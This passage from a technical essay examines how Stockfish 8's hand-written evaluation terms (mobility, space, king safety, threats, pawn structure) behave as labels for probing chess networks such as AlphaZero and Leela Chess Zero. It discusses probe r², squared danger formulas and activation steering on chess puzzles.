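The threshold has the opposite effect on one-sided labels, because a probe can predict much of the label from the amount of material. If every side had the same middlegame space score above the threshold, the phase alone would predict the label with an r² of 0.69. The threshold also makes the highest 5% of space scores easier to pick out in Schut and colleagues' test, since nearly all of them require a fairly full board.

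Pawns can also raise r². In the 2022 formula, only pawn positions determine whether a square is safe, and the other pieces affect only which squares count twice. A probe on the raw input could therefore predict part of the label from a few central pawns. One post in the mobility thread calls Stockfish's space evaluation "a little strange" because it seems redundant.

### Mobility and space during AlphaZero's training

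McGrath and colleagues plotted r² for every Stockfish label across the network's blocks and over training, but their discussion gives no figures for mobility or space. It lists threats, material and imbalance among the labels that become harder to predict in later blocks, but not mobility or space.

The paper reports that many labels start becoming more predictable at around 32,000 training steps, about when mobility starts to help predict AlphaZero's value output. Elsewhere, it places mobility's gradual entry into the value output between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, so these timings are approximate. A second training run produced much the same plots, so the timing is unlikely to be an accident of one run. However, the second run used the same labels, so it can't reveal errors in them.

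The network's structure suggests where mobility should appear. In the first block, the patterns for diagonal moves cover three squares at most. Each further block can extend this by two squares, so the patterns can't cover the longest possible move, seven squares, before the third block. Knight moves are short enough for the first block. A probe for mobility should therefore improve over the first few blocks even if the network handles every piece equally well. McGrath and colleagues give this explanation for the steady rise they saw in labels related to threats.

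After those blocks, an r² below 1 could reflect Stockfish's exclusions and bonuses, the sparsity penalty, or something AlphaZero had not learned. A label for the plain number of legal moves would help separate these possibilities, but the 116 custom labels don't include one.

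## King safety

Players call a king unsafe when they think an attack on it would probably succeed. A static evaluation can't play the attack out, so Stockfish 8 uses warning signs, such as missing pawns in front of the king and enemy pieces aimed at the squares around it. It combines most of these signs into one number and squares it, which makes king safety much harder for a linear probe to predict than a simple count.

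### Pawn shelter and the danger number

Stockfish first scores the pawns on the three files nearest the king. It starts from 258 units and subtracts points where the king's own pawn is missing or has advanced, and where an enemy pawn is approaching. If a side can still castle, Stockfish scores both the king's present square and the square it would reach by castling, then uses the higher score, so a king in the centre can score as well as a castled one.

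Stockfish draws a zone around the king, made up of the adjacent squares and the same squares shifted one step towards the opponent. An enemy knight, bishop, rook or queen that attacks any square in the zone counts as an attacker. As in the mobility term, a rook's attacks pass through queens and friendly rooks. In the forum thread *Question about king safety scaling*, started by Abildskov, Alexander Litov, the programmer of another engine, reports that his king safety code added almost no playing strength until rook and bishop attacks could pass through such pieces.

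If there is at least one attacker, Stockfish 8 computes a danger number:

$$D = \min(807,\ nW) + 101a + 235u + 134(r+p) + C - 717q - \tfrac{7}{5}s - 5$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $n$ | attacking pieces, plus squares next to the king that enemy pawns attack |
| $W$ | sum of the attackers' weights: 78 for a knight, 56 for a bishop, 45 for a rook, 11 for a queen |
| $a$ | attacks by these pieces on squares next to the king |
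| $u$ | attacked squares next to the king that only the king defends |
| $r$ | attacked squares in the zone that nothing defends |
| $p$ | 1 if one of the defender's pieces is pinned to the king, otherwise 0 |
| $C$ | points for checks the attacker could safely give next move |
| $q$ | 1 if the attacker has no queen, otherwise 0 |
| $s$ | the pawn shelter score |

The queen has the lowest attack weight, probably because it also adds to $C$ through other terms. A safe queen check from a distance adds 695. A queen check next to the king, on a square that another piece supports and only the king defends, adds 997. Safe checks add 874 for a knight, 638 for a rook and 538 for a bishop. Later versions have different attack weights.

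Programmers added several of these ingredients in the months before Stockfish 8. The term for undefended squares in the wider zone dates from April 2016, when Savard (2016), in *Dev Builds » 20160408-1822*, described a penalty that excludes squares the king itself defends. A month later, Savard (2016), in *Dev Builds » 20160506-1804*, added a small penalty for checks from squares that are unsafe or occupied. This penalty is not part of $D$, and Savard calls it "multi-purpose" because it also detects pins, discovered checks and overloaded defenders. The king safety label therefore includes some tactics that players would call by other names.

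The zone also grows from eight squares to twelve when the king moves from g8 to g7. A white knight on e3 attacks f5, so it counts as an attacker of a king on g7 but not of a king on g8. In May 2017, Stéphane Nicolet, a Stockfish programmer who posts as snicolet, limited the zone to eight squares, explaining that the sudden change in size could make Stockfish overestimate the danger (snicolet 2017, *Dev Builds » 20170516-0228*). Stockfish 8 came out before this correction.

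The formula gives little weight to defenders. A defending piece lowers $D$ if it guards a square that would otherwise count as undefended, or if it makes a check unsafe, but the formula has no count of defenders to offset its count of attackers. Vizvezdenec (2019), in *Dev Builds » 20191116-1629*, added one to Stockfish only in November 2019, to stop the engine from overrating an attack when the opponent has enough defenders.

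### Why Stockfish squares it

The last step turns the danger number into a penalty in the engine's usual units:

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} \min\left(\dfrac{D^2}{4096},\ 1652\right) & \text{if } D > 0 \\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } D \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The cap of 1,652 is the middlegame value of two bishops. The danger number reaches it at about 2,600.

Such a curve reflects the common belief that a lone knight near the king is seldom a problem, but that each further attacking piece adds more danger than the one before. Jon Dart, who wrote the engine Arasan, adds in Abildskov's thread that the effect eventually levels off, because another piece adds little to an attack that is already strong. His engine uses an S-shaped curve for this reason.

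Stockfish used to have an S-shaped curve as well, stored as a table of 400 values. Nicolet (2016), in *Dev Builds » 20160916-0630*, replaced it with the capped square in September 2016, crediting the idea to a contributor, hxim. In a comment quoted by MahmoudUthman in *couple of questions regaring king safety*, Nicolet argued that the new formula saved a memory access and 24 lines of code, and that the S shape had turned out to be unnecessary. The change passed testing under the looser limits for simplifications, after 9,649 short games and 53,494 longer ones. Those games didn't show that danger to a king grows with the square of this number, which a researcher assumes when using the label as a measurement.

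Stockfish 8 subtracts the penalty for attacks on the king from the middlegame value only. The endgame value includes small penalties for possible checks, but its main regular component is a deduction of 16 units for each step between the king and its nearest pawn. Players would call that king activity or good endgame technique. As pieces leave the board, the phased label therefore shifts from measuring attack to measuring how close the king is to its nearest pawn.

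### Adding one attacker at a time

Suppose Black has castled, with a king on g8, a rook on f8, a knight on f6 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. White has a queen on h4, a knight on g5 and a bishop on e2, and White's other pieces are not attacking the zone. Assume Black's pawn shelter scores 150, so it lowers the danger number by 210.

White's queen attacks h7, and the knight attacks f7 and h7. Black defends both squares with another piece besides the king, so neither counts as undefended. The bishop then moves to d3 and also attacks h7, and later a rook comes to h3, behind the queen. The last row shows the position with all four attackers after the players have exchanged queens.

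| White's attackers | $nW$ | $101a$ | Deductions | $D$ | Penalty | Penalty as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen, knight | 178 | 303 | −215 | 266 | 17 | 0.07 |
| Queen, knight, bishop | 435 | 404 | −215 | 624 | 95 | 0.38 |
| Queen, knight, bishop, rook | 760 | 505 | −215 | 1,050 | 269 | 1.08 |
| Knight, bishop, rook (no queens) | 537 | 404 | −932 | 9 | 0 | 0.00 |

A single bishop move multiplies the penalty by more than five. The danger has grown, since White now attacks h7 three times and Black defends it only twice. But the penalty rises this sharply because the formula multiplies the number of attackers by their weights and later squares the total.

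In the earlier position with only two attackers, placing Black's knight on d7 instead of f6 leaves only the king defending h7, and White threatens checkmate by taking there with the queen. The danger number rises from 266 to 1,498 and the penalty from 17 to 547 units, or 2.2 pawns. That penalty is far too small if it is White's move, because White can checkmate immediately, but it may be too large if it is Black's move, because Black can put the knight back on f6. Stockfish gives the same king safety score in both cases because the term doesn't depend on whose turn it is. In a game, the search would distinguish the two cases.

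### A few positions dominate the variance

In most positions from human games, neither side has a serious attack, so the king safety penalty is small or zero. A few positions have penalties in the hundreds. Because r² is based on squared errors, these few can affect it more than all the others combined.

Suppose the king safety penalty averages 20 units with a standard deviation of 12 in the 95% of positions that are quiet, and 400 with a standard deviation of 150 in the 5% that are dangerous. The overall variance is about 8,120, and differences among the quiet positions account for less than 2% of it. A probe that predicted 20 for every quiet position and 400 for every dangerous one would have an r² of 0.84. It would detect a strong attack, but it would give any two quiet positions the same score, so it could not be used to determine which has the safer king, which is what players discuss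 most of the time.

The full label is less lopsided because it includes the pawn shelter, which varies in quiet positions too. With a standard deviation of 60 units, the shelter would account for 31% of the variance if it varied independently of the penalty. But a probe can predict much of that variance from the positions of a few pawns, even on the raw input. A middling r² for king safety could therefore come from using the pawns in front of the king, recognising extreme attacks, or both.

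The sign of the label also affects what a test measures. A high score for White's king means good shelter and no penalty, so when Schut and colleagues took the top 5% of positions on White's king safety, they selected well-protected kings and left the endangered ones in the other 95%. The highest values of White's score minus Black's come mostly from positions where Black's king is under heavy attack, so this difference and the one-sided label test quite separate abilities.

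### What squaring hides from a linear probe

Imagine a network that represents every ingredient of the danger number perfectly, each in its own activation. A probe could add them up with the right weights and recover most of $D$, but it couldn't square the result. The square of a sum contains products:

$$(x+y)^2 = x^2 + 2xy + y^2$$

If the other ingredients of the danger number cancel out, a safe knight check alone gives a penalty of 186 units and a safe queen check alone gives 118. Together they give 601, which is 297 more than the sum, so no pair of fixed weights produces all three numbers. Programmers use this kind of interaction deliberately. When Nicolet (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20180730-0626*, added a measure of enemy pressure near the king to the danger number, the stated benefit was mainly its interaction with the checks and pins already included.

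The loss in r² depends on how often the danger number $D$ is positive. If $D$ is normally distributed and positive in half of all positions, a probe with perfect access to $D$ reaches an r² of only 0.51 on the squared penalty. If $D$ is positive in 16% of positions, the best possible r² is 0.22. A researcher who saw 0.22 would probably conclude that the network encodes little about king safety, even though in this example it encodes Stockfish's danger number exactly.

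Taking the square root of the penalty before fitting the probe would raise these two limits to 0.73 and 0.37. They would still be below 1 because Stockfish sets every negative value to zero, so a king with no attackers nearby and a king that is almost in danger get the same score. Changing the engine to print $D$ itself would remove both problems, at least where there is an attacker to count.

AlphaZero's blocks are nonlinear, so the network could in principle compute the square itself, and the probe could then read it. Training puts some pressure on the network to represent how attackers reinforce one another, since that affects who wins, but none to reproduce a curve that starts at exactly zero and is capped at the value of two bishops.

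### When the queens come off

The last row of the earlier table shows the effect of $q$. Exchanging queens removes a penalty of more than a pawn, although White's knight, bishop and rook still attack h7. The programmers evidently found a large deduction useful. Players agree that a queen exchange usually relieves an attacked king, but few would say that three attackers next to the king are worth nothing.

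A linear probe has trouble fitting this jump. It can easily detect whether White has a queen, but the weight it gives that fact changes the prediction by the same amount in every position. In Stockfish's formula, losing the queen removes 269 units in one position and none in another where there was no danger.

Exchanges on the far side of the board also change the label, because the penalty counts only toward the middlegame value. Trading a pair of rooks lowers the phase by 29 out of 128, which shrinks a penalty of 269 by 61 units, or a quarter of a pawn, even if neither rook was involved in the attack. In *Dev Builds » 20170518-0119*, snicolet (2017) wrote that the king danger score was "a pure midgame term" and that this kept the engine from properly judging neutral exchanges on the other flank. From then on, a fraction of the danger also counted in the endgame.

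Stockfish 8 also looks for attackers only if the attacking side's pieces, excluding pawns, are worth at least as much as a queen. A rook and a bishop fall short, so even a king caught in a mating net by those two pieces gets no danger penalty. In a note on a follow-up change, snicolet (2017, *Dev Builds » 20170518-0124*) called it natural to continue the calculation further into the endgame once king danger counted there.

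### How Stockfish's own network judges kings

Stockfish allows an unusual check of the label, because for some years it contained both the handcrafted evaluation and NNUE, the neural network that later replaced it. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, compared the two in Stockfish 14.1. They drew 100,000 positions at random from a dataset generated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero. For each position they recorded both static evaluations and the phased scores of 13 handcrafted terms, including king safety.

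They first treated the network as a black box and fitted a linear regression to predict its evaluation from the 13 scores. They measured how much each term mattered by its Shapley value, which is the average increase in r² from adding the term to the regression, taken over all the orders in which the terms can be added. They did the same for the handcrafted evaluation.

| Term | Contribution to r², NNUE | Contribution to r², handcrafted | Ratio |
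|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 | 0.72 |
| Winnable (adjusts for how hard the position is to win) | 0.187 | 0.147 | 1.27 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 | 1.23 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 | 0.52 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 | 0.64 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 | 0.23 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.37 |
| Space | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.24 |
| The other five terms together | 0.007 | 0.018 | |

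King safety is the third most important term in the handcrafted evaluation but the sixth in the network's. Its contribution falls by more than three quarters from the first to the second, the largest relative drop of any term.

Shapley values should add up to the r² of the whole regression. The handcrafted column adds up to 1, as expected, because that evaluation is the sum of the terms. The NNUE column adds up to 0.75, but Pálsson and Björnsson write that the 13 terms explain less than half of the variation in the network's evaluation. The two figures may come from different fits. Even after allowing for the lower total, king safety's share drops from 8.6% to 2.5%, so the finding still holds.

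Part of the drop could still come from the label, which squares the danger number. If NNUE used the same number without squaring it, a linear regression on the squared version would also give king safety a reduced share. The low contribution shows that the network's evaluation doesn't follow Stockfish's penalty, but it doesn't show whether the network rates different kings as in danger or only penalizes the same danger by a different amount.

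Pálsson and Björnsson probed the network at its input and after its first hidden layer. They used linear probes with an L2 penalty, which shrinks the weights but, unlike McGrath and colleagues' L1 penalty, does not push most of them to zero. Every term was easier to predict after the first layer than from the input, so the network had learned something related to each. Agreement on king safety was generally low, though it was somewhat better with many pieces on the board and rose again in one of the groups with very few. That rise might have little to do with attacks, because the endgame score depends on the distance between the king and its pawns.

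Pálsson and Björnsson also searched the dataset for positions where the handcrafted evaluation and NNUE disagreed about which side had a clear advantage, and inspected these by hand. The handcrafted evaluation often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king immediately. NNUE's evaluation more realistically reflected whether such an attack would achieve anything. They conclude that NNUE clearly captures king safety and evaluates it better than the handcrafted term does.

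This part of the evidence is the most informative about chess but the least systematic. Pálsson and Björnsson don't say how many positions they inspected or how often each evaluation was right. Looking for sharp disagreements is a good way to find the handcrafted term's worst mistakes, but it doesn't show how common they are. The direction of the error is still plausible, because the formula rewards an available check regardless of what follows.

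### When the stronger evaluator disagrees

Replacing the handcrafted evaluation with NNUE immediately gained Stockfish 80 Elo, which corresponds to a match score of about 61% against the older version. It would therefore be odd to count every departure from the handcrafted king safety score as the network's error. If the intended concept is how likely an attack is to succeed, some of those departures are improvements.

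The 80 Elo gain doesn't show that the network is right whenever it disagrees with the handcrafted evaluation. The gain measures the evaluation as a whole, and a network could gain that much from passed pawns and threats while being no better at judging kings. Testing king safety would require taking positions with equal material where the two disagree about the king, then finding out by deep search or by playing them out which prediction was better. Pálsson and Björnsson's inspection is a first step toward such a test.

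If Stockfish's label shares 60% of its variance with the real danger to the king, a network that represented that danger perfectly, and nothing else relevant, would have an r² of 0.6. A cruder network that only counted nearby attackers might reach 0.8, because Stockfish mostly counts attackers too. AlphaZero's r² for king safety could therefore fall as it got better at chess during training, which would look like lost knowledge on a plot of r² against training time.

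### Kramnik's reading of the games

Kramnik reviewed the games between AlphaZero's checkpoints without seeing any numerical results, and his comments on king safety don't depend on Stockfish's formula.

He noticed that king safety improved in unbalanced positions between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps. The earlier version underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices, and overestimated its own attacks. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, the network became better at predicting which attacks would work. The later version sometimes accepted material its opponent sacrificed for an attack, defended accurately and won with the extra material.

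The first of these observations fits the regression by McGrath and colleagues, in which Stockfish's king safety score began to help predict AlphaZero's value output at about 32,000 steps. The agreement is encouraging because neither the regression nor the quirks of the label could have influenced Kramnik. But his is only one expert's opinion, and he was judging games, in which the search helps the network find attacks and defences. A version that defends better might evaluate danger more accurately, or its move suggestions might lead the search to the right defence sooner.

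Kramnik's second observation is harder to match with a Stockfish label because, according to Pálsson and Björnsson, the handcrafted term is bad at distinguishing sound attacks from unsound ones. A checkpoint that has learned to recognize when a frightening attack will fail should predict less danger from it than Stockfish's formula does. If AlphaZero improved between 64,000 and 128,000 steps in the way Kramnik describes, a probe for the king safety label might miss the improvement or register it as a growing error.

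## Threats

A chess player makes a threat when the next move would win something unless the opponent prevents it. Whether an attack is a threat in this sense depends on the next few moves, which a static evaluation doesn't examine. Stockfish's threats term instead sorts attacks by type and adds a fixed bonus for each.

### What Stockfish counts

The bonuses below are in internal units, with 248 units to a pawn on the printed scale. They come from Docs.rs' *pleco_engine 0.1.6*, which translates a version slightly later than Stockfish 8 into the programming language Rust. Stockfish 8 has the same values, except that its bonus for a pawn's attack depends on the type of target.

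| Feature | Middlegame | Endgame |
|---|---|---|
| Knight or bishop attacks a pawn | 0 | 33 |
| Knight or bishop attacks a knight | 45 | 43 |
| Knight or bishop attacks a bishop | 46 | 47 |
| Knight or bishop attacks a rook | 72 | 107 |
| Knight or bishop attacks a queen | 48 | 118 |
| Rook attacks a pawn | 0 | 25 |
| Rook attacks a knight | 40 | 62 |
| Rook attacks a bishop | 40 | 59 |
| Rook attacks a rook | 0 | 34 |
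| Rook attacks a queen | 35 | 48 |
| King attacks one weak pawn or piece | 3 | 62 |
| King attacks several | 9 | 138 |
| An attacked pawn or piece has no defender | 48 | 27 |
| A safe pawn attacks a piece | 192 | 175 |
| A pawn could safely advance and attack a piece | 38 | 22 |

The Rust program appears to store the values for knights, bishops and rooks one place off, so that a knight attacking a queen earns the bonus meant for attacking a rook. The table above follows the order in Stockfish's own code. A post in the forum thread *Added an eval hash to SF* reproduces that code from a later version. A researcher who generated labels with the Rust program would get different threat scores, even though the list of constants is the same.

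A knight or bishop gets no bonus for attacking a pawn that another pawn defends, and a rook gets none for attacking any pawn-defended target except a queen. A queen's attacks have no bonus of their own but can earn the one for undefended targets. As in the mobility term, a rook's attacks pass through a friendly rook, so the threats term includes some captures that aren't yet possible.

Programmers call an attacked, undefended piece "hanging". Chessprogramming wiki's *Hanging Piece* distinguishes this from a piece that is en prise, which may be defended, but not adequately. A queen that a knight attacks and a pawn defends is en prise because a queen is worth much more than a knight, but Stockfish's bonus for hanging pieces doesn't apply.

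If $n_k$ is the number of attacks of type $k$ by one side and $p_k$ the bonus for that type, the side's score is

$$\text{threats} = \sum_k p_k\,n_k$$

The threat terms count features of the board, but their bonuses come from tuning. In the middlegame, a knight gets a larger bonus for attacking a rook than for attacking a queen, even though the queen is worth almost twice as much. This may be because the queen escapes more easily, or because another term already rewards such attacks. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20141023-1710* records that Nicolet retuned the threat bonuses with SPSA in October 2014 and changed how Stockfish scored hanging pieces in the same update. The first test ended after 7,598 games with a score of 50.8%, or about +6 Elo. It measured both changes together, so it doesn't show whether 48 is the right bonus for attacking a queen.

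### A queen for 0.39 pawns

After 1.e4 d5 2.exd5 Qxd5 3.Nc3, White's knight attacks Black's queen, which has no defender. White gets 48 units for the attack and another 48 because the queen is hanging. Black's queen attacks three pawns, but White defends all of them, so Black's middlegame score is zero. Only two pawns are off the board, so the phased value equals the middlegame value, and the label is 96 units, or 0.39 pawns.

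It is Black's turn, so Black moves the queen and loses nothing. The table compares this with two positions in which Black overlooks the attack.

| Position | To move | Threats, White minus Black | What White can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 3.Nc3 | Black | 0.39 | nothing |
| After 3...a6 | White | 0.39 | a queen, worth 10.1 |
| After 3...e6 | White | 0.19 | a queen for a knight, worth 7.1 |

The first two scores are equal because the threats function doesn't use the side to move. In the formula Cafiero reproduces from a later version, Stockfish computes the score for one side, swaps the colours on the board, computes it again and subtracts.

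The third position scores half as much because a pawn on e6 defends the queen. Both bonuses are far smaller than the value of the material White wins. This does no harm in a game because the quiescence search takes the queen and counts the material.

A post in the thread *evaluate loose pieces* explains that players hang a piece when they lose it by failing to move or protect it. Whether this happens depends on whose turn it is and on the rest of the position. Another contributor writes that forks, checks and pawn advances can rescue a hanging piece, so it is hard to tell from a static evaluation whether the piece will be lost. The same contributor suggests raising the penalty as the number of hanging pieces grows, because the opponent can't save them all. Stockfish 8 adds the same 48 units for each, so two hanging knights score twice as much as one. A player would see a much bigger difference,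 because one threatened knight can usually move away, but if two are threatened, the second is often lost.

Larry Kaufman says that a bonus for attacks on loose pieces is standard in engines and that he introduced it in Rybka. The bonus evidently helps a search program, but as a measurement it is closer to a list of attacks than to an estimate of what they will win.

### Probing AlphaZero for threats

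McGrath and colleagues report relatively low r² for probes predicting Stockfish's phased threats score. In well-trained networks, r² rises over the first blocks, peaks early and then drops sharply. Probes do much better on the paper's yes-or-no labels for whether a side can capture the opposing queen and whether that side is threatened with checkmate. They predict the checkmate label more accurately in deeper layers.

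These results make it unlikely that AlphaZero ignores threats. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the r² of the Stockfish score may be low because AlphaZero weights the various threats differently, or because it spreads the information over so many activations that the sparsity penalty keeps a probe from using it all.

A difference between AlphaZero's and Stockfish's values for threats can explain a lower r² only if AlphaZero has already combined the threats into a total using its own weights and no longer holds the separate counts in a readable form. If separate activations held the count for each type of attack, a probe could multiply each count by Stockfish's weight, regardless of the weight AlphaZero gave that attack.

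A probe may fit Stockfish's threats term poorly even when the network detects every attack, because the network may value the attacks differently. For example, Stockfish gives 192 units for a pawn attacking a defended knight and 96 for a knight attacking a hanging queen. A network that valued these attacks by the material at stake would give 565 (a knight minus the pawn) and 2,513. If the two types of attack vary independently and with equal variance, a probe that can read only the network's total would reach an r² of 0.40.

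The second explanation depends on the unit of the labels. Suppose the network has one activation per square that equals 1 when a hanging enemy queen stands there. To add 0.39 pawns for such a queen anywhere on the board, the probe needs 64 weights of 0.39. With the study's smallest $\lambda$, 0.003, these weights add 0.07 to the penalty. If the threats label has a standard deviation of half a pawn, its variance is 0.25, and the penalty for this one type of threat, out of more than a dozen, is already 30% of that.

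If the labels were in centipawns rather than pawns, the weights and their penalty would be 100 times larger, but the variance would be 10,000 times larger. The penalty on the same 64 weights would then equal only 0.3% of the variance, and sparsity could hardly explain a low r². McGrath and colleagues don't state the unit when they describe the probes.

Part of the contrast may also come from the scoring. The yes-or-no labels were tested on balanced data, but the threats score was tested on ordinary positions, where serious threats are rare. Suppose a readout from the network is 1 when a side can capture the queen and 0 when it can't, plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. On balanced data, it is right 95% of the time, which is 0.90 on the scale used for the yes-or-no labels. If the capture is possible in only 3% of ordinary positions, the same readout has an r² of 0.24, because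 small errors in the other 97% outweigh the signal. A researcher comparing 0.90 with 0.24 would conclude that the network represents one label much better than the other, although both numbers describe the same information.

This doesn't explain the drop in later blocks, since McGrath and colleagues scored the threats label the same way at every block. As with material and imbalance, they suggest that the network either uses the information and then discards it, or encodes it non-linearly. For threats, a more specific possibility is that early blocks may collect attacks, much as Stockfish does, while later ones compute what the attacks achieve. A late block that represented Black's queen as lost after 3...a6 and safe after 3.Nc3 would represent threats better than Stockfish's function does, and a probe on it might well have a lower r². The rising accuracy for the checkmate label fits this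 account, because that label already depends on what a move would accomplish.

### Threats and the moves of Leela Chess Zero

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) uses Stockfish's terms without fitting probes to them. It studies a Leela Chess Zero network, a transformer with 15 layers and 768 numbers for each square of the board. The researchers switched off the contributions of all layers after a chosen one and sent the result through the policy output to see which moves the network would favour if it stopped there. These truncated networks play recognisable chess. In the researchers' tournament, the full network rated about 2,270 and the version without its last layer about 1,670.

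Sandmann and colleagues tested every layer of the network on 10,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with one clearly winning line. The full network solved 88.6%. In some of the puzzles it failed, a middle layer had the right answer. They call these forgotten puzzles, and they collected 8,648 more from the full Lichess database.

In this larger set, 87.3% of the solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of the puzzles the network plays a quiet move instead. The network still looks ahead, since later moves of the solution are represented in its activations and affect the probability of the first move. The training objective also favored the correct move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on these positions, it spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on that move. They therefore suspected that the network had learned a general preference for safe play, which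 overrides the solution in the last layers.

To measure this preference they needed a score for safety, and they took Stockfish 8's king safety and threats terms, partly for comparison with earlier work. For a position $s$, let $m$ be a legal move, $s_m$ the position after it and $\pi_\ell(m)$ the probability that layer $\ell$ gives it. The layer's preference for a term $c$ is

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big]$$

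A layer's preference is the average change in the threats score across moves, weighted by the probability the layer gives each move. If a layer gives 70% to a move that raises White's threats by 40 centipawns and 30% to one that lowers them by 20, its preference is +22 centipawns.

Early and middle layers favour moves that increase the player's own threats and endanger the opponent's king. Later layers give more weight to moves that protect the player's king and reduce the opponent's threats. By the end of the network, the four preferences are about equal.

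### Scoring the position one move later

Stockfish gives a move the same score at every layer, so the shift must come from the network choosing different moves. Errors in the label instead affect whether "safety" is the right name for what changed.

Subtracting one score from another removes some of the error. If Stockfish overrates an attack on one side of the board, it will usually overrate it just as much after a quiet move on the other side, so the errors cancel. They are less likely to cancel when the move is a capture, which changes the material, the attackers and the defenders at once. In the forgotten puzzles, 77.9% of the correct first moves are captures.

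A capture can also leave the position in the middle of an exchange. Suppose White's bishop takes a knight on f6 and Black's g-pawn can take back, which makes the trade even. Stockfish scores the board before Black recaptures, so Black gets a bonus of at least half a pawn for attacking the bishop, and White loses the bonus for attacking the knight because the knight is gone. If White instead sacrifices the bishop for a pawn on h6, Black gets the same bonus. An even trade, a sound sacrifice and a blunder can therefore all raise the opponent's threats by the same amount.

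Late layers could thus seem to give more weight to the opponent's threats partly because they favour fewer captures. In one example from Sandmann and colleagues, early layers favour greedy captures and a late one favours a quiet rook move. But captures often reduce the player's own threats too, so they wouldn't explain why early layers favour moves that increase those threats. The king safety scores shift in the same direction as the threat scores, which also supports the researchers' interpretation, although the king safety scores have problems too.

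Another error arises because Stockfish gives both sides' threats the same weight, regardless of whose turn it is. After a player moves, the opponent can answer the player's new threats or immediately carry out existing threats of their own. In the opening above, White can attack Black's queen with 3.Nc3, which raises White's threats score by 0.23 pawns, or with 3.c4, which raises it by more than 0.8. Black moves the queen in both cases. Most players choose 3.Nc3 because it develops a piece, but a layer that preferred 3.c4 would look far more aggressive by this measure.

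Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they use the terms as proxies and score only one step ahead. Running the quiescence search after each move, before scoring the position, would remove many of the unfinished exchanges. Reporting captures and quiet moves separately would show how much of the shift depends on captures.

### Steering the network away from safety

To test whether the preference for safety causes the network to forget solutions, Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations directly. For each term and layer, they computed the direction in which a small change would most increase the full network's preference for that term, averaged over positions from ordinary games:

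$$g_\ell = \mathrm{E}\big[\nabla_{h_\ell}\,\Delta c_L\big], \qquad h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{E}\lVert h_\ell\rVert}{\lVert g_\ell\rVert}\,g_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ stands for the activations after layer $\ell$, $L$ for the last layer and $\alpha$ for the strength of the change. At $\alpha = -0.5$, the change is half the typical size of the activations and pushes against the preference. The researchers tried strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, chose the best one on half the puzzles and tested it on the other half, repeating this for 200 random splits.

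The largest gain came from steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats at layer 13, just before the last layer. This raised the share of the 10,000 puzzles it solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. With $\alpha$ at −0.5, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed and failed 129 it had previously solved. With the same steering, it solved 71.7% of the separate set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The unsteered network fails every puzzle in that set, so steering can't cause losses there, and the net gain on the 10,000 puzzles is a better measure of the overall effect.

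The 519 new solutions include 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles among the 10,000 and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. About 1,140 puzzles were unsolved at the start, so these percentages imply roughly 450 forgotten puzzles and 690 that no layer had solved. Some 280 of the new solutions are therefore to forgotten puzzles, and nearly 240 are to puzzles that no layer had solved. Removing an override can't explain the second group. Steering seems to make the network play more boldly in general, which helps whether or not a middle layer had found the answer.

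As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with 50 random directions, which did much worse than the safety terms. This shows that not just any disturbance of that size helps. But random directions are an easy control to beat, because they are almost unrelated to anything the network uses. Even with only 768 dimensions, a random direction's typical cosine with a given direction is about 0.04. Almost any direction that changes which moves the network prefers might do better.

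Steering therefore supports the claim that a preference in the late layers suppresses solutions, and that Stockfish's terms can be used to roughly locate it. It doesn't validate the threats score as a measure of threats. The label affects the steering direction only through the scores it gives to moves, and a cruder label could rank the moves similarly. Since most solutions to the forgotten puzzles are sacrifices, a score for how much material a player leaves open to capture might work just as well. Sandmann and colleagues found that steering with other Stockfish terms also beat the random directions, though the gains were smaller and less consistent than for the safety terms.

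A stricter control would use directions computed in the same way from simple facts about a move, such as whether it is a capture, gives check or leaves a piece where the opponent can take it. If steering with one of these recovered as many puzzles, the experiment would still show that the network is too cautious in these positions, but Stockfish's threat values would not have contributed to the result.

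## Pawn structure and passed pawns

Pawns can't move backwards, so players regard damage to a pawn structure as lasting. Stockfish scores the structure in its pawns term. It has a separate term for passed pawns, which have no enemy pawn ahead of them on their own file or the adjacent files. McGrath and colleagues also programmed simple counts of isolated, doubled and passed pawns, which researchers can compare with the engine's scores.

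### Which pawns count as weak

An isolated pawn has no pawn of its own colour on the neighbouring files. Isolated pawns have the same definition in Stockfish and in chess books, but doubled pawns do not. In chess books, any two pawns of one colour on the same file are doubled. Stockfish 8 counts them as doubled only if one stands directly in front of the other, so it counts pawns on c2 and c3 but not pawns on c2 and c4.

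In May 2016, Nicolet simplified the doubled-pawn rule "with psq table compensation", according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20160513-1101* (2016). The psq (piece-square) tables belong to the material term, so some of the weight probably moved from the pawn label to the material label. The longer of the two tests ended with 13,417 wins and 13,404 losses, which suggests the engine played about equally well with either version of the rule.

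Chess sources define backward pawns differently. Chessprogramming wiki's *Backward Pawn* describes a pawn that friendly pawns can no longer defend and that can't safely advance because an enemy pawn controls the square in front of it. The chess writer Hans Kmoch's definition, reproduced in the wiki's *Backward Pawns*, also requires the pawn to be on the second or third rank with no enemy pawn ahead of it on its file. The same page calls his definition somewhat ambiguous because it doesn't specify whether an isolated pawn can also be backward.

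Stockfish's backward-pawn rule from around 2016 appears in Next Chess Move's *Backward simplication*. It applies to a pawn below the fifth rank whose neighbours are all further forward. The engine checks every square the pawn must cross to draw level with the nearest neighbour, and classifies the pawn as backward if an enemy pawn controls or occupies any of them.

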